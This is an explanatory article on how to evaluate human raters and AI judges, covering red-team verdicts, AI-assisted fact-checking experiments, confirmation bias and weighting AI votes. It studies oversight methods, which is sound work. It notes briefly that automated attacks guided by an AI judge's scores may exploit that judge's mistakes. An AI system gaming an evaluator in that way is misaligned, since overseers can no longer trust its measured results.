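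The lab that will act on the verdicts should write the definition, because it has to decide how much risk to accept. It needs specialists to explain what information would make an attack easier, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* also recommends involving user groups who may be at risk. If the definition is careless, the test may not measure harm. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

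The definition also has to specify whether a useless answer to a dangerous request counts. Under Wan and colleagues' criterion, a response about weapons or hacking counts if the model agrees and offers steps, even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. A lab could split the verdict, as Coyne recommends for other ratings, by asking separately whether the model complied and whether the answer would help someone do harm. Any careful rater could answer the first question, so only the second might need a specialist. Wan and colleagues wrote their criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before labelling the main set, so they couldn't change it after seeing the results.

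People who write attacks should not give the final verdict on them. They know what they were trying to get, so they may read success into a vague answer, and they may want the credit. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming, attackers rated their own success, and adding their ratings to those of the three reviewers lowered yes-or-no agreement from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.49. The drop is small and doesn't show that the attackers exaggerated, but independent reviewers are easy to arrange. The attacker can still explain what the attack was meant to achieve.

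The same separation makes sense for automated attacks. Some of them use an AI judge's scores to improve the next attempt, so they may end up exploiting that judge's mistakes instead of eliciting more harmful responses. A different judge, or a person, should decide whether they succeeded.

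## Does AI assistance change who rates well?

An AI model can help human raters as well as replace them, and that help may change which raters do best. A careful rater who lacks specialist knowledge may gain a lot from an assistant that finds relevant evidence, while another rater may accept whatever the assistant suggests.

### Two ways to combine people and AI

With rater assistance, the AI gives raters helpful information before they decide, such as a critique that points out a possible bug. With routing, an AI judge answers every item and gives its confidence. The developer keeps the confident answers and sends the doubtful items to people.

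AI assistance has a mixed record. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate. Routing tries to give people only the items they are likely to judge more accurately than the AI.

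### The Google DeepMind experiments

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both designs on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge searched the web and checked each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid checks that gave that verdict.

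The researchers also had 475 people from Prolific rate the sentences without help, and used their majority vote for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The people were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. The AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences.

| Method | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person without help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people without help | 80.6% |
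| AI judge alone | 87.7% |
| AI judge, with people deciding doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| AI judge, with people who saw its evidence deciding doubtful cases | 91.3% |

The best combination made 29% fewer errors than the AI alone. Practice may explain part of the last improvement, because the people who saw the evidence worked in a later round. When practised raters decided the doubtful cases without help, overall accuracy was 90.3%.

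To find out what the assistant should show, the researchers gave nine versions of its output to separate groups of about 70 people, while a tenth group worked without help. Only one version significantly improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. Bridgers (2024) had described this check in an earlier talk, *Scalable Oversight*. When the AI was right, its full report (evidence, reasoning and verdict) raised people's accuracy from 71% to 86%. When it was wrong, people who saw the report did significantly worse than those without help. The evidence alone raised accuracy to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

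If the AI is right on a share a of the items, showing its verdict improves accuracy only when

a × (gain when the AI is right) > (1 − a) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

On the doubtful sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time, a 23-point loss when it was wrong would cancel a 15-point gain when it was right. If the AI were right 90% of the time, no possible loss would cancel that gain. A full report might therefore do well in a trial on ordinary items but fail on the difficult ones that routing leaves to people.

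### Confirmation bias

A person and an AI can beat either one alone even if the person never evaluates the AI's arguments. Suppose a rater knows 30% of the answers to a four-option quiz and guesses the rest, while the AI is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. The rater alone scores 47.5%. The rater scores 72% by answering the questions they know and copying the AI on the others. But this rater can't catch the AI's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, which is where a developer most needs help.

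Recchia and colleagues suggest that this strategy contributed to the success of a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. They re-analysed 399 of its conversations about general-knowledge questions. People who ended up with the right answer had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got it wrong had sent 5.6. People who sent none did best. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions may also prompt more messages. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they had little knowledge of their own to draw on.

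In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 75% of the questions, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. This group finished with 73% accuracy and the other with 74%, so neither did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

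People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A small increase can be reasonable. If research exposes a fifth of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one, someone who was 75% confident should be 79% confident after finding nothing. But failing to find a contradiction means little if the rater doesn't know where to look. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

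### Do tools produce better training labels?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested whether better-equipped raters produce a better reward model. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. The researchers then added each set to the same starting data, trained a reward model on each combination, and averaged each model's scores on several benchmarks.

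| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The notes, a strict procedure, search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the test, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could easily be noise. The last gain is much larger, but it can't all be credited to AI help. Raters had to use a search engine for factual questions and have an AI run any code, and they could not leave the decision to an AI. In a separate comparison, letting AI judges filter the data without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1.

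### Does help narrow the gap between raters?

These experiments compare groups, so they don't directly show whether AI help brings weak raters closer to strong ones. The nearest evidence comes from DeepMind's raters, whose accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained experience. By then the evidence display no longer helped them, and a full report with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. If strong raters respond to help as these experienced raters did, help may narrow the gap partly by making strong raters less accurate.

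AI assistance could also create a gap between raters who are equally good alone. Suppose two raters are each 75% accurate without AI. With AI, one accepts all of its verdicts, while the other rejects half of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 90% | 60% |
| Checks the verdicts | 90.5% | 77% |

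The two look the same when the AI is usually right, but differ greatly on hard items. Knowing when to distrust an AI may depend on attitude as well as knowledge. In the earlier study of AI-suggested labels, people who liked AI less corrected more of its mistakes.

### Should an AI judge count as one more voter?

An AI judge's vote should be weighted by its accuracy, as a person's should. DeepMind's AI judge would get a log-odds weight of 1.96 for its overall accuracy, compared with 1.10 for one person. But its accuracy varied too much for a fixed weight. On sentences where its confidence was low, its weight would be 0.43, less than half of one person's. On the others it would be about 2.5, slightly more than two people's combined. Routing approximates this weighting by using only the people's ratings when the AI's confidence is low and only the AI's rating when it is high.

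These weights assume independent errors, but the people in the experiment probably made many of the same mistakes. A majority of five independent raters with 75% accuracy would be right about 90% of the time. The real groups, with 5.5 ratings per sentence on average, were right 80.6% of the time. An AI judge that makes different mistakes may therefore improve accuracy more than another similar person would.

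The developer should count the AI judge's verdict as only one vote. If raters see that verdict before they answer, its mistakes also affect their votes, so the developer should collect their answers first. Adding more AI judges may help little if they share mistakes, as with a majority vote of three on red-team verdicts. Where raters represent the public, an AI judge may predict their answers but should not get a vote.

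### Why matching a panel is easier than being right

Researchers often test an AI judge by comparing it with the average or majority verdict of a panel. Combining verdicts removes some individual mistakes, which makes the panel easier to match than any one member. Suppose five people and an AI judge are each right on 70% of two-way questions and err independently. Any two people agree on 58% of the questions, but the AI agrees with the panel's majority on 63.5%, so it appears better than the people although it is equally accurate.

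A fairer test is whether an AI judge agrees with the panel's average score at least as well as one panel member agrees with the average of the others. Some AI judges pass this test. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed whether 900 chatbot responses supported users' control over their own lives. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the human average, while individual crowdworkers scored 0.32 against the average of the others.

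The advantage often disappears when the people are better at the task. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AI judges of software engineering work. When judging how well a message explained the reason for a code change, GPT-4 agreed with the panel at 0.75, higher than the 0.69 among individual raters. But a held-out person reached 0.78, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

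Focusing on items that divide people can also make an AI judge look better than it is. On the most disputed summaries of code, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to agree with the panel much better than the panel's own members did. When He et al. put a held-out person in the AI's place, that person showed a similar advantage. The panel members agreed less because the researchers had picked items on which those same people disagreed.

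An AI judge may rank responses well and still misjudge how far apart they are in quality. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts scored six models' answers to 413 management problems. An AI judge's rankings correlated with individual experts' rankings at 0.47, while two experts' rankings correlated at 0.34. But the AI put the best and worst models 1.8 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 1.1 for the experts. Arnal and colleagues say this exaggeration inflated the correlation. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers.

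Even a fair comparison with a panel measures agreement, not accuracy. If a panel is wrong on a fifth of the questions, a judge that copies its mistakes will match it perfectly, and one that is always right will match it only 80% of the time. Agreement also depends on who is on the panel. Bavaresco (2025) found that AI judges' reliability varied with the task and the expertise of the human judges. In the MultiPref study, AI judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

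### Judging research proposals

AI judges have done poorly on a task where experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of people outside their pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, this rose to 68% for preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about.

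The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart out of five. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone outside the labeller's discussion pair. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time. The figure was 83% for the pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

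The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. Changing the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

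The labels are opinions about which project looks better, and nobody carried out the projects to check. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and suspected that both the researchers and the models could do better with more effort.

### AI forecasters

AI does much better on forecasts, which eventually have a right answer. The Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment disagree about whether the evidence shows that models now match superforecasters. To settle the question, models and superforecasters would have to answer the same new questions on the same day.

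If a rater and an AI forecast equally accurately, using both forecasts may still be best. Averaging two equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the avoidable squared error. An AI forecast could also help check a rater's choice before the outcome is known, as long as it doesn't come from the model that wrote the response.

### Testing raters alone and with AI

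A developer whose raters will use AI should test them with and without it. The score without AI shows what a person can contribute as an independent check. The score with AI shows how well they will do the actual job, and the difference shows whether AI helps that person. Each candidate needs two sets of questions of similar difficulty, and some candidates should start without AI and others with it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

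The assisted test should include plenty of items on which the AI is wrong, just as a red-team test needs plenty of harmful responses. A handful is too few to identify candidates who accept everything the AI says. The developer can score the items the AI gets wrong separately from those it gets right, then weight the two scores to match the mix in the real work.

Neither score will stay valid for long. DeepMind's most helpful display stopped helping once the raters had more practice, and a new version of the assistant will make different mistakes. The developer should therefore repeat both tests when the raters gain experience or the assistant changes.
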